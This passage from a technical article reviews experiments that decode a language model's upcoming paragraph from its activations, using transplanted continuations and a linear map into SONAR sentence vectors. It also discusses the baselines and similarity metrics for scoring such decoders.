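2. Gemma 2 27B turned each passage into a writing task that specified a type of document, a title, a vaguely worded list of topics and an approximate length.
3. Llama carried out each task, which produced a million texts.
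4. They split these texts at every double newline and obtained about ten million paragraphs.

So the web pages supply only the topics, and Llama wrote every paragraph that the decoder has to predict. A "paragraph" in this data set is any text between two double newlines, so a heading on its own line counts as one.

The new data removed the most serious dependence between cases, but they also changed what the test measures. In the Gemma texts, the second paragraph had a different topic from the first, so a decoder could not succeed by repeating the first paragraph's topic. In an ordinary essay, consecutive paragraphs usually share a subject, so a decoded paragraph on the right subject may reflect only what the model has been writing about, and not what it will write next. The 2024 paper had already noted that, in texts without abrupt changes, it is hard to separate information the model has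 retained from earlier text from its preparation for later text.

The task also became harder. With the same embedding model, the average cosine similarity to the original was 0.33 for Llama, compared with 0.79 for Gemma. Llama's smaller size may explain part of the drop, and so may the structure of the texts. When an essay has mentioned migraine twenty times, the model can retrieve the subject from any of those mentions, so it has little need to store it at the paragraph break. In the Gemma texts, the first words after the break often had to name a new topic, so the model had to have that topic ready at the break.

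### How the continuations fail

The 2025 paper prints five randomly selected examples. The outputs are all fluent, but none has quite the right subject.

| Original paragraph | Continuation from the transplant |
|---|---|
| Closing advice on managing migraine triggers | Closing advice on sleep habits |
| Report on a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto | Report on a conference, with blanks for year, place and field |
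| How startups and investors are preparing for new rules | Recent developments in quantum computing |
| Conclusion about the concept of meritocracy | Conclusion about the concept of "nothingness" |
| Company president's statement about a storage facility | The heading "Expected outcomes:" |

The most common failure is a well-written paragraph about a different subject, though it is often the same kind of paragraph as the original. For example, the migraine text and the sleep text both begin with "Understanding", give health advice, and end by encouraging the reader to act. The texts on meritocracy and nothingness share the words "In conclusion, the concept of" and differ at the next word, where the subject appears.

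The saved last layer can explain a shared first word, and stock phrases can explain several more. Once the model has written "In conclusion", it can continue with "the concept of" without more information from the altered break. The subject, however, has to come from that break through attention, and in this example it did not.

The conference report fails in another way. It opens "The [Year] conference, held on [Date] at [Location]" and goes on to put brackets in place of the speakers and their topics. The model had enough information to describe a past event, but lacked the details. Llama also leaves such blanks when it has its full context but no name to use. In the storage facility example, the original text attributes its quotation to "[Name], President of Murphy Brothers Contracting".

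Five examples are too few to estimate how often the method works. A language model judged a larger sample and rated 43% of the continuations as being at least in a field related to the original's. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the method as inconsistent, since it can miss the task completely or follow the original quite accurately. This split would make sense if the first sentence decides the outcome, because the model continues with the subject of that sentence whether or not it is correct.

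The fluency is a drawback for someone monitoring a model. Nothing in the paragraph about sleep shows that it is wrong, while the unfilled brackets at least show where information is missing.

### Rescaling the activation and taking more samples

Pochinkov attributes most of the failures to the model losing the information in the altered break. To fix this, Pochinkov has proposed scaling up the transplanted activations so that they dominate the new text, or generating several continuations and choosing the best.

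The simplest form of rescaling would have no effect. Llama and Gemma divide each vector by its own magnitude before an attention module or an MLP reads it, and again before the final matrix. If the experimenter doubles the saved vectors at every layer, this step cancels the doubling and the model produces the same text. The experimenter would have to amplify only what distinguishes the saved vector from the one the blank prompt has at the same position:

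h*(1, ℓ) := b(ℓ) + α (h(i, ℓ) − b(ℓ))

Here b(ℓ) is the blank prompt's own vector at layer ℓ, and an α greater than 1 strengthens the difference. Another option is to directly increase the attention weights from new tokens to the altered break. Either change could push the model further from the states that occurred in training. The 2025 paper includes no results for any kind of rescaling.

In later experiments on which layers and token positions matter, Pochinkov and colleagues generated 64 continuations in each condition. In the layer tests, they kept the one most similar to the reference text. A single continuation can differ from the reference by chance, so the best of 64 gives a better idea of what the activation makes possible.

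Choosing the best of 64 continuations does not give a working decoder, because the choice requires the reference text, which someone who wants to know what a model is about to write doesn't have yet. It also raises the score of any method, including a blank prompt that sometimes produces text on the right subject by chance, so a fair comparison must give the baseline the same number of attempts.

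Without the reference text, one could look for what the samples have in common. This would have worked for renewable energy in the 2024 trials, where two of the three continuations mentioned it, but it would have failed for astrophysics because all three continuations had artificial intelligence in common.

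## Mapping activations to a text autoencoder

A continuation decoder often loses the subject of the paragraph in the first sentence. Pochinkov and colleagues also tried a method that avoids this problem by predicting the meaning of the whole next paragraph in one step. The method uses a text autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a passage into a single vector and the other reconstructs the passage from it. A trained map predicts the next paragraph's vector from the language model's activations, and the second network turns that vector into text.

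### How SONAR turns text into a vector and back

The autoencoder in these experiments is SONAR (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023), which Meta built mainly for translation. Its encoder reads a sentence in any of 200 languages, and its decoder writes it in any of them. Both have 24 layers and started from the weights of an older translation model. The encoder averages its output over all the tokens into one vector of 1,024 numbers, and the decoder has to write the whole sentence from that vector. In most translation models, the decoder can instead attend to every token of the input.

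Many embedding models have only an encoder, which is enough for comparing texts but can't write text from a vector. If a map predicted a vector for such a model, we could only look up which known texts have similar vectors. SONAR's decoder makes the prediction readable. (A natural language autoencoder, a later method, runs the other way round, from an activation to a description in words and back to the activation.)

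The training loss for SONAR has three terms:

loss = translation + 0.1 × distance + 0.01 × reconstruction

The distance term is the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation, and the reconstruction term measures how well the decoder restores a sentence from a corrupted copy. Reconstruction has a small weight because it interferes with translation. When Duquenne and colleagues gave plain reconstruction full weight, the decoder copied sentences almost perfectly, scoring 94.6 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, but the BLEU score for translation into English fell from 33.2 to 17.6.

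SONAR therefore preserves meaning better than wording. In one example, about a professor commenting on research, "cautioned" becomes "warned" and "early days" becomes "early stages". This suits predicting future text, where the exact wording can't be predicted anyway.

In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) trained a model that writes by predicting one SONAR vector per sentence, and found that reconstruction got worse for sentences longer than about 250 characters. The migraine paragraph from the Llama experiments has nearly 300 characters. Still, when Pochinkov and colleagues encoded paragraphs with SONAR and decoded them, the decoded paragraphs had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to the originals, so SONAR's capacity is not the main limit on the results for paragraphs.

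Small errors in the vector matter more for some kinds of content than for others. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes adding slight random noise to the vector of a sentence that gave a cost range of $7.7 million to $87 million. The decoded wording was nearly intact, but the range became $77 million to $87 million in some runs, $7.7 million to $8.7 million in others, and $7,700 to $8,700 in one. SONAR may make some of these errors even without noise. Negation is also a problem. The vector for a sentence saying that funding "may be available" had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the vector for the same sentence with "may not", and only 0.96 to the one with "may very well". Training a map to minimise distance in this space therefore puts little penalty on getting a "not" wrong.

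SONAR's decoder is also a language model and can add content of its own. Duquenne and colleagues warn that correct information in a decoded sentence may come from the decoder's language modelling rather than from the vector. Similarly, a plausible detail in the decoded paragraphs may have no basis in Llama's activations.

### From the paragraph break to a SONAR vector

The map starts from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the double newline before a paragraph. Its input is not the residual stream itself but what each attention module and each MLP adds to it, the terms a_k and m_k from the earlier formula. These outputs show each component's contribution separately, whereas neighbouring layers of the stream largely repeat each other. The method has five steps:

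1. Run Llama on the text up to the paragraph break and save the outputs of the attention module and the MLP in each of the last 12 layers.
2. Join these 24 vectors into one long vector r.
3. Normalise each number in r by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Multiply the result by a learned matrix and add a constant, which gives a prediction of the next paragraph's SONAR vector.
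5. Give the predicted vector to SONAR's decoder, which writes the paragraph.

In symbols, with μ_j and σ_j for the mean and standard deviation of the j-th number, steps 3 and 4 are

x_j = (r_j − μ_j) / σ_j

ŝ = W x + b

SONAR's encoder turns the paragraph that Llama wrote next into a vector s, and training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error |ŝ − s|². The weights of Llama and SONAR stay fixed. Normalisation stops the few dimensions with very large values from dominating the training, and it keeps the map linear.

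Pochinkov and colleagues trained the map on 100,000 paragraphs, after estimating the means and standard deviations from about the same number. They made ten passes through the data in batches of 1,024, for roughly 980 updates. The learning rate started at 0.00002 and fell by a fifth after each pass. They also used weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 10⁻⁷.

Each of Llama's vectors has 3,072 numbers, so 24 of them make an input of 73,728. The matrix needs a weight for every pair of input and output numbers:

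73,728 × 1,024 + 1,024 ≈ 75.5 million parameters

The forum account of the experiments gives a different width, 61,440, which corresponds to 20 vectors and a map of 62.9 million parameters. Yet it lists layers 16 to 27, counting from zero, which are the same 12 layers as in the paper. One of the widths may be a mistake, or the two accounts may describe different runs. The forum account also gives a different amount of training data, 99% of about a million paragraphs.

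According to the forum account, a map that used only the second half of the layers did as well as one that used all of them, or slightly better. The first half's outputs therefore seem to add little that the map can use.

### What a validation loss of 0.784 means

The forum account reports a loss of 0.750 on the training data and 0.784 on validation data, which the map had not seen. It does not explain the scale, but it does say that the map predicts normalised SONAR vectors and that the training used mean squared error. If each number in the target has a variance of 1 and the loss is the average squared error per number, a map that ignored its input and always predicted the mean vector would have a loss of 1. The share of variance the map explains is then

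R² = 1 − 0.784 = 0.216

or about 22%. The small gap between the two losses suggests that the map did not simply memorise its training examples.

Because Llama samples its text at random, even a perfect decoder would score below 100%. One could estimate the maximum score by having Llama generate the paragraph several times from the same full context and measuring how much the SONAR vectors vary around their average. Without this estimate, we can't tell how much of the remaining 78% the map missed and how much was impossible to predict.

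Pochinkov and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, but it hardly improved on the linear map despite having about nine times as many parameters. Its validation loss was 0.758, so it explained about 24% of the variance on the same assumptions. They left its detailed results out of the paper because the improvement was not appreciable.

The two maps also did well and badly on much the same paragraphs. Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.82 between the scores of the two maps, compared with 0.43 between those of the linear map and the continuation decoder. Linearity therefore does not seem to limit the linear map's performance. The activations at the break may contain little more that any map could use, or the text may be too unpredictable. Both maps also use the same loss function, which causes problems of its own.

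### Why squared error produces vague text

The paper's five randomly selected examples show how the map's output differs from that of the continuation decoder, which missed the subject in all five.

| Original paragraph | Text decoded from the map's prediction |
|---|---|
| Closing advice on managing migraine triggers | Advice on managing migraine symptoms, with "preventing them" in two consecutive sentences |
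| Report on a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto | Report on a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne |
| How startups and investors are preparing for new rules | One sentence about new investment rules and transparency |
| Conclusion about the concept of meritocracy | Conclusion about "the legacy of pluralism" |
| Company president's statement about a storage facility | The same sentence twice, about looking forward to the opening of new premises |

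The subjects of the map's paragraphs are right or close, but the writing is worse and most of the details are wrong or missing. For example, the conference report ends with exhibitions on "poetry, poetry, and literature". A language model judging a larger sample also rated the map's paragraphs closer in subject than the continuations, but less coherent.

Squared error can explain the vagueness. Suppose that, given the activations, two paragraphs are equally likely to come next and have the SONAR vectors u and v. If the map predicts p, its expected squared error is

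½ |p − u|² + ½ |p − v|² = |p − (u + v)/2|² + ¼ |u − v|²

Only the first term on the right depends on the prediction, and it is zero when p is the midpoint of u and v. If u and v are 2 units apart, predicting the midpoint always gives a squared error of 1. Predicting u gives an error of 0 when the first paragraph comes next and 4 when the second does, an average of 2. So training pushes the map toward predicting the midpoint, even though Llama will never write a paragraph with that vector.

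*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* gives examples of SONAR decoding such averages. The midpoint of "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library" decodes to "I like to walk in the park". This counts as a success in the paper, which tests whether points between two sentences have intermediate meanings. As a prediction of upcoming text, it would be wrong whichever of the two sentences came next. In another pair, one sentence describes a restaurant with terrible food and slow service, and the other describes a restaurant with excellent food and prompt service. Their midpoint decodes to a description of a restaurant with excellent food and slow service.

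Longer sentences can turn into nonsense. When one sentence described a well-planned journey and another a badly planned one, a random point about equally far from both decoded to a "pernicious intercontinental journey" that "was not aware of any substantial obstacle arrangements".

Many different paragraphs could follow a real paragraph break. If they all concern migraine but give different advice, their average keeps the topic and blurs the advice, which is the pattern in the table. The loss also suggests how strong this effect is. A well-fitted regression that explains 22% of the variance makes predictions that lie, on average, only √0.216 ≈ 0.46 times as far from the mean vector as real paragraphs do. SONAR's decoder therefore receives vectors much closer to the centre of the space than those of normal text.

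This probably also explains why the text is repetitive. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model that predicts groups of tokens as vectors, notes that squared error measures only the distance to the target, not whether the predicted vector is valid. The map can therefore produce a vector that no text would have, and SONAR's decoder has had little training on such vectors. In a few informal tests with random noise, Pochinkov found that SONAR's output began to break down when the cosine similarity to the original vector fell below about 0.9. A well-fitted map that explains 22% of the variance has an average cosine similarity to its target of roughly 0.46, measured from the mean vector. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that many predictions fall outside the range where SONAR works reliably.

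Unlike the fluent mistakes of the continuation decoder, the clumsy text at least gives the reader some warning that the prediction is uncertain.

### Earlier attempts to predict future vectors

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, had run into a more extreme form of the problem in earlier experiments on modelling the trajectories of language models. They took 100-token passages from the Pile, had Mistral write 20 more tokens, and tried to predict the activations of the new tokens from those of the first 100. They tried to predict either the activation at the 120th token or a combination of the activations from tokens 100 to 120. They used small neural networks, transformers and fine-tuned language models, and tried several ways of compressing the input, including averages and learned projections.

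A grid comparing every prediction with every target showed stripes, because the predictions were nearly the same for every input. If the predictions had been good, each would have been most similar to its own target, and the grid would have shown a bright diagonal.

The team then replaced the activations with text embeddings. A single-layer network now produced a faint diagonal, a sign that its predictions were related to their own targets. With more layers, the diagonal disappeared and only stripes remained, even when the loss was lower. The team concluded that the grids might be an unreliable way to judge the predictions.

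Another possible explanation is that the network moves its predictions towards the mean of all the targets, which can lower squared error when the input contains little information about the target. Loss alone is therefore a poor measure of a decoder, and it helps to check whether each output matches its own target better than it matches other targets. The SONAR map would pass this check at least roughly, since its five printed outputs are about five different subjects and most of them fit their own paragraph.

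### Training on words and adapting the decoder

The forum account suggests two remedies: computing the loss on the decoded words, or fine-tuning SONAR to cope with inexact vectors. Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, tried the word-based loss on a related problem. Their model reads the SONAR vectors of the sentences so far and predicts the vector ŝ of the next one. SONAR's decoder, with its weights frozen, then assigns a probability to each word w_i of the real next sentence, given ŝ and the real words before it:

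loss = − Σ_i log P(w_i | ŝ, w_1, …, w_(i−1))

The error signal passes back through SONAR's decoder to the model that predicted ŝ.

When two paragraphs are equally likely, the best vector under this loss is one from which the decoder would write either paragraph with probability one half, committing to one after the first few words. The loss does not favour the average. If a vector's decoded text mixes the two paragraphs, the loss is high because the decoder gives a low probability to both of the real ones. SONAR may not have a vector that works as the best one would for a given pair of paragraphs.

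Dragunov and colleagues trained models of the same design with each loss on simple children's stories and had GPT-4o rate the continuations of 512 stories. The largest model scored 1.3 for coherence when trained with squared error and 6.0 when trained with the loss on words. An ordinary language model of similar size scored 8.1. The two sentence-level models had the same architecture, so the loss probably accounts for most of the difference between their scores.

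*Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) presents SONAR's successor and trains a model to predict the next sentence from the vectors of earlier sentences. Here too, the training uses a loss on words, although an initial stage still predicts the next vector directly.

Another approach is to predict a distribution over vectors and sample from it. Barrault and colleagues argued for this because one context can have several plausible continuations with different meanings. They used diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a vector, so repeated runs can produce different sentences. In the comparison by Dragunov and colleagues, a diffusion model scored 2.9 for coherence, better than the model trained with squared error but well below the one trained with a loss on words. Sampling would still suit decoding activations, because several samples could show which continuations are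 likely.

For each segment of its output, the model in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* predicts probabilities over a fixed list of learned vectors and combines them, weighted by those probabilities. This keeps the output within the range of the learned vectors, but it can still produce a blend because the model averages the vectors and is still trained with squared error.

Duquenne and colleagues had already fine-tuned SONAR's decoder to handle some inexact vectors. They picked random points between the vectors of a sentence and its translation and trained the decoder to write the translation from them. This raised the BLEU score for reconstruction from 32.4 to 41.7. But all of these points lie between the vectors of two sentences with the same meaning, so they are much easier to decode than a prediction that averages different paragraphs. Dragunov and colleagues trained SONAR's decoder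 together with their own model, which lowered the loss by more than 10% without significantly improving summaries. In a test that required finding a number in a long text, however, accuracy rose from 21.6% to 41%.

These models predict text from the vectors of earlier sentences rather than from another model's activations, so their gains may not carry over to the map. Better text would also be harder to interpret. If SONAR's decoder learned to write good paragraphs from poor predictions, it would be supplying the missing content itself, and the score could rise even though the map had extracted no more information from Llama's activations.

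### Outlines of whole documents

Pochinkov and colleagues also used a linear map of the same form to predict an outline of an entire document before Llama had written any of it. The map's input came from the newline token after the prompt. To create the targets, they had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarise each finished text in at most five numbered points, each with at most two short subpoints. SONAR's encoder then turned each outline into a single vector.

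GPT-4o-mini compared the decoded outlines with the originals and rated 61% as having at least a minor subject match and 54% as having at least a moderate one. Only 24% shared at least minimal detail, which the scoring guide describes as very limited overlap, such as a single shared concept. For single paragraphs, more than half shared at least minimal detail. As an upper bound for comparison, Pochinkov and colleagues used outlines that another model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote with access to the full text.

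One original outline covers rising college costs, types of student loans, the consequences of debt and responsible borrowing. The decoded version begins with "1st Grade School Expenditure", continues with second and third grade, adds "Privacy Policy", and then repeats "Increased Expenditure" more than ten times. It keeps the general topics of education and money but omits student loans. In another example, the discovery of *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, becomes the "discovery of small-scale dinosaurs". The decoded version of an outline about waterfowl along the Pacific coast is better, with the right birds, their habitats and conservation.

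Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that a model of this size either doesn't plan at the scale of an outline or holds the plan in a form that a linear map can't recover. SONAR could also explain the result. Its designers built it for sentences, and an outline of up to five points and ten subpoints has to fit into the same 1,024 numbers. Gemma's outlines don't test this, because they never pass through SONAR. Encoding and decoding the original outlines would show how much SONAR loses before the map adds any error.

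The subject scores are also weak evidence of planning, because the prompt already contains the document's title and a list of its topics. A decoder could get the subject right by recovering information from the prompt. The details are a better test, since the topics in the prompts were deliberately vague and Llama had to supply the specifics. But a match on details requires only one shared concept. An outline about student loans will almost certainly mention debt, so some of the 24% may reflect only the subject.

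## Comparing decoded text with what the model writes: baselines and similarity scores

A reader can tell that a paragraph about migraine symptoms is closer to one about migraine triggers than a paragraph about sleep is. To compare decoders over many paragraphs, Pochinkov and colleagues needed a numerical similarity score. They also needed comparison texts to show what a decoder with no information would score and what the model would score on a second attempt.

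### What each comparison controls for

The blank baseline is what Llama writes from an empty prompt with no activation inserted. Two unrelated passages of English prose usually have some similarity, and the blank baseline shows how much of a decoder's score comes from that alone.

The cheat-K baselines add the first K tokens of the reference text to the empty prompt, with K = 1, 5 or 10. A language model can predict a lot about a paragraph from its opening words, so a decoder that recovered only those words could produce a similar text. Some paragraphs' opening tokens reveal more than others. If a section begins "** Simple Recipe for an Organic One-Pot Pumpkin Soup", cheat-1 includes only the asterisks that mark bold type, and cheat-5 stops just before "Organic". Pochinkov and colleagues left out cases where the added tokens made up more than half of the reference text, so cheat-10 covers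 only paragraphs of at least 20 tokens.

In regeneration, Llama writes the paragraph again from its full original context, which controls for the randomness of sampling. A decoder should only have to come as close to the reference as this second version does.

The last comparison encodes the reference with SONAR and decodes it again. It matters only for the autoencoder map and shows how much similarity the map would lose even if it predicted every vector perfectly.

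### The scores

Pochinkov and colleagues used three automatic measures. Two are cosine similarities, one computed with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 embedding model and the other with the older all-mpnet-base-v2. The third, BLEURT-20, is a network trained on human ratings to score how well a text conveys the meaning of a reference. A dash means the paper gives no average for that combination.

| Text compared with the reference | Qwen 3 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | BLEURT-20 |
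|---|---|---|---|
| Blank baseline | 0.20 | – | 0.192 |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.364 |
| Cheat-5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.396 |
| Autoencoder map (linear) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.404 |
| Regeneration | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.619 |
| SONAR round trip | 0.94 | – | – |

Both decoders do much better than the blank prompt and much worse than regeneration. The map beats the continuation decoder on all three measures, but its lead over cheat-5 depends on the measure. On BLEURT the lead is 0.008, while individual scores have standard deviations of 0.144 for the map and 0.102 for cheat-5. If the two sets of scores were independent, distinguishing this difference from chance would take roughly 2,000 paragraphs. The nonlinear version of the map scored 0.395, just below cheat-5.

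Individual results also vary a lot on the embedding measures. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the standard deviation is 0.20 for both decoders, slightly more than the gap of 0.18 between their averages, so the continuation decoder probably did better than the map on many paragraphs.

Pochinkov also calculated BLEU and ROUGE scores, which count shared words and word sequences, but gave them little weight because the task is not translation. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words and ROUGE-2 the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words. "The bridge opened in 1937" and "In 1937 the bridge opened" have a ROUGE-1 of 1 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.75, so reordering lowers these scores much less than it lowers exact match. But synonyms don't count as matches, and stock phrases raise the scores. For example, the phrase "In conclusion, the concept of" would raise the score of the continuation about nothingness,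 even though that continuation has the wrong subject.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

The three measures have different ranges, which makes the raw numbers hard to compare. One solution is to set the blank baseline to 0 and regeneration to 1:

normalised score = (score − blank) / (regeneration − blank)

For the continuation decoder with Qwen 3, this gives (0.43 − 0.20) / (0.82 − 0.20) ≈ 0.37.

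| Method | Normalised, Qwen 3 | Normalised, BLEURT-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation decoder | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Cheat-5 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Autoencoder map | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Researchers often use a ratio of this form when they copy activations from one run into another. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies it to a model that counts letters. The experimenters insert a state from a prompt about the word "apple" into a run on "ada" and calculate the share of lost performance that this restores. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) does the same for models that read values from bar charts.

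That second study calculates the ratio for each example, after checking that no denominator is close to zero. With paragraphs, near-zero denominators would be a real risk. For example, if regeneration scored 0.25 on a paragraph, the blank prompt 0.20 and a decoder 0.40, the decoder's normalised score would be 4. The table avoids this problem by averaging the scores first, then dividing the differences between the averages.

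Cosine similarity does not rise in proportion to shared content, so a normalised score of 0.56 does not mean that the map recovered 56% of the information in a paragraph. Scores can also exceed 1, as the SONAR round trip does at 1.19, because it starts from the reference itself, whereas regeneration produces a new paragraph.

The blank baseline probably puts the zero point too low for the map. The map learned what Llama's essays generally look like from 100,000 paragraphs, but an empty prompt gives Llama no information about the data set. A fairer zero point would be the text that SONAR decodes from the average paragraph vector, or the map's output for activations from an unrelated essay.

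### What "5+ tokens" means

The abstract of the 2025 paper states that the decoders recover information equivalent to "5+ tokens of future context", because they score about the same as cheat-5. This figure describes how useful the decoded information is, not how far ahead it reaches. The map predicts the subject of a whole paragraph, and the result is about as close to the reference as what Llama writes after seeing five tokens.

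Two methods can have the same average score but recover different kinds of information. Cheat-5 gives Llama the exact wording of the opening, which may or may not reveal the subject. "Understanding your migraine triggers" reveals it in about four tokens, while "In conclusion, the concept of" is six tokens long and ends just before the subject, "meritocracy". The cheat-5 average therefore mixes paragraphs that Llama could reconstruct well with others where the opening gave it almost no useful information. The map rarely recovers exact wording but often gets the subject roughly right. A language model judging the texts rated the map above cheat-10 on subject but below cheat-5 on details.

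How much a revealed token raises similarity also varies between data sets. In the 2024 experiment with Gemma, revealing two tokens raised the average similarity from 0.03 to 0.70. In the Llama experiment, which used the same embedding model, the average was only 0.44 with five tokens revealed, probably because fewer of the paragraphs open by naming their topic.

Pochinkov and colleagues found that Llama could infer the paragraph very well with 10 revealed tokens, and about as well with 20 as with 100. No decoder could therefore be rated much above 20 tokens on this scale, however much it recovered. The embedding model may cause part of this plateau, because similarity in overall meaning hardly changes when a text gets a few more details right.

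Embedding models may also give too much weight to the opening words, which Pochinkov and colleagues mention as a possible confounder. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted filler into documents and measured how much the embeddings changed. Filler at the start reduced the similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than filler at the end. The bias remained when they shuffled the sentences, so it does not come only from writers putting important information first.

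Cheat-K texts benefit from this bias because they begin with the same words as the reference, whereas the map has to predict the opening. If the measure treated all parts of the paragraph equally, the map's texts might score as well as Cheat-K texts with K above five.

Whether the bias affects these scores depends on the embedding model. *PosIR* (2026) found a bias towards the beginning in Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a larger relative of the model that Pochinkov and colleagues used. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) tested how well several models find a passage that answers a question. When the answer moved from the first 100 characters of the passage to beyond the 500th, the score fell from 85.2 to 71.1 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, but only from 93.0 to 90.7 for NV-Embed-v2. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026), one model's bias followed its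 training data, and training on questions about the ends of texts made it favour endings. Finding out whether the smaller Qwen model has the bias would require testing it directly.

A simple remedy is to delete the first K tokens from both texts before embedding them. This would also remove an advantage of the continuation decoder, which can get its first token with very little effort. Comparing the decoder with cheat-1 is still necessary, because the first token can influence the rest of the paragraph even after it is deleted. This comparison measures what the rest of the activation adds better than a comparison with the blank baseline does.

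The map has a less obvious version of the same advantage. Its input includes what the last 12 layers add to the residual stream, which makes up much of the vector Llama uses to predict the next token. The map can therefore learn which paragraphs tend to follow which opening tokens. Training the same map on Llama's next-token probabilities alone would show how much of the original map's score comes from information about the next token.

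### One reference or many

Regeneration scores 0.82 rather than 1 because Llama writes a somewhat different paragraph each time. Several regenerations make a fairer target than a single reference because they show the range of paragraphs Llama might have written from that point.

If r_1 to r_m are regenerations, the most obvious score for a decoded text d is its average similarity to them:

average score = (1/m) Σ_j cos(d, r_j)

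This reduces the noise in each paragraph's score. It should hardly change the average over thousands of paragraphs, because the original reference is a random sample, so lucky and unlucky matches cancel out.

The average also favours vague text. Suppose Llama is equally likely to write either of two paragraphs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees). A decoder that writes one of them exactly scores 1 against that one and 0.5 against the other, for an average of 0.75, and regeneration would average the same. A blend whose embedding lies halfway between them is 30 degrees from each, so it scores 0.87, higher than regeneration. Scoring against a single reference has the same effect over many paragraphs. This may have helped the autoencoder map, since squared error pushes its predictions towards such averages, while a continuation is about one subject.

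Scoring each text by its similarity to the nearest regeneration would correct for this. In the example, an exact copy of either paragraph would then score 1, and the blend would still score 0.87. Using more regenerations gives every text a better chance of a close match, so every method should be scored against the same number of them.

How the fresh samples are generated also matters. *using base lcm to monitor llms* describes a project that trained a model to predict later paragraphs as SONAR vectors and scored its predictions by cosine similarity. The controls were a fresh sample from Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 1 and text from Gemma-3-270M, a far smaller model, at temperature 0. Samples at temperature 1 are more varied than those at 0.3, the temperature in the 2025 study, so they usually set a lower ceiling. The Gemma control is useful because an elaborate predictor has little value if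 a small language model predicts the text equally well.

Keeping the best of 64 decoded texts, as Pochinkov and colleagues did when they compared layers, has a much larger effect on the score. If similarities follow a bell curve, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.1 between samples from one activation, the score would rise to 0.66 and the normalised score from 0.37 to 0.74, even though the activation would contain no more information.

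Repeated attempts also help blank prompts. The language model judge placed 4% of the texts from blank prompts in a field related to the reference. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, at least one of 64 would succeed 93% of the time.

### Scoring by likelihood

All these methods compare finished texts. Another option is to skip the writing and calculate how probable the reference becomes when the decoder has the activation. For N paragraphs with references r_n and activations a_n, the average gain is

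G = (1/N) Σ_n [log p(r_n | a_n) − log p(r_n | blank prompt)]

The probability of each reference comes from its tokens in order:

log p(r | a) = Σ_t log p(r_t | a, r_1, …, r_(t−1))

The decoder receives the correct earlier tokens at every step, as in *Future Lens*. The blank run, a control that *Future Lens* lacked, receives them too, so what both runs can infer from those tokens cancels out.

With logarithms to base 2, the gain is in bits. Suppose the next word is "meritocracy", a single token for simplicity, and the activation raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.1. The gain is log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Once the word is in the text, it makes later mentions more likely in both runs, so they add little to the gain. The measure thus counts the subject roughly once, where it first becomes clear. One can also leave out the first token and see how quickly the gain fades over the rest of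 the paragraph.

Likelihood needs no embedding model or judge, and it removes the randomness of sampling from the decoder. It also gives credit for words the decoder might not write in a single sample. If the decoder assigned a 30% probability to "meritocracy" and the model writes that word, the decoder earns some credit even if it would usually write another word.

Work on compressing text into vectors already uses this measure. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) defines information gain as a text's cross-entropy without the vector minus its cross-entropy with the vector, which is the gain defined above for a single text. The researchers optimised each vector to reproduce a known text, so their results show how much a vector can hold rather than how much a model's activations contain about upcoming text. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) uses the same formula and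 reports that information gain describes capacity better than a token count does and is fairly stable across data sets. Bits might also be a better unit than tokens for scoring decoders, because the value of a revealed token differed greatly between the Gemma and Llama experiments.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, come closer to predicting future text. They split passages of web text into three parts of 16 tokens each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads the first two parts, and an encoder compresses its activations at each token of the middle part into 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768. The decoder, another copy of Llama with a small set of trained weights, receives these concepts and predicts the last part. It never sees the first two parts as text. The training loss is

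loss = − Σ_t log p(s_t | s_1, …, s_(t−1), concepts)

where s_1 to s_16 are the tokens of the last part. The loss fell steadily during training, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the encoder passes on more and more useful information. Some of the improvement could also come from the decoder getting used to web text. Subtracting the loss of a decoder trained without the concepts would separate the two. The reference is also existing web text, not Llama's own output. Huang and colleagues tried training the decoder to match Llama's predicted probabilities instead, with similar but slightly worse results.

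A likelihood score can mislead in several ways. A transplanted activation may disturb the model so much that it assigns low probabilities to ordinary words and punctuation, which can hide a real gain in predicting words about the subject. A few tokens can dominate the average, because a decoder that gives the actual word a probability of one in a million loses about 20 bits on that word alone. A decoder with a high likelihood score may still write a poor paragraph by itself, because during scoring it is always given the correct earlier words and never has to recover from its own mistakes.

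Comparing the map with the continuation decoder is also harder. SONAR's decoder can assign a probability to the reference, but it is a different language model with its own vocabulary and prior over text. Its gain would need a separate baseline, such as the probability it assigns to the reference when given the average SONAR vector.

The blank prompt creates a further problem for both decoders. An activation that records only that the text is an educational essay will make almost every reference in the data set more probable. The gain will be positive even if the activation holds nothing about the particular paragraph. Replacing the blank prompt with activations from other paragraphs removes this effect:

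specific gain = log p(r_n | a_n) − average over m ≠ n of log p(r_n | a_m)

If the gain is still positive on average, the activations must contain something that distinguishes their own paragraphs from the others.

### Matching tests
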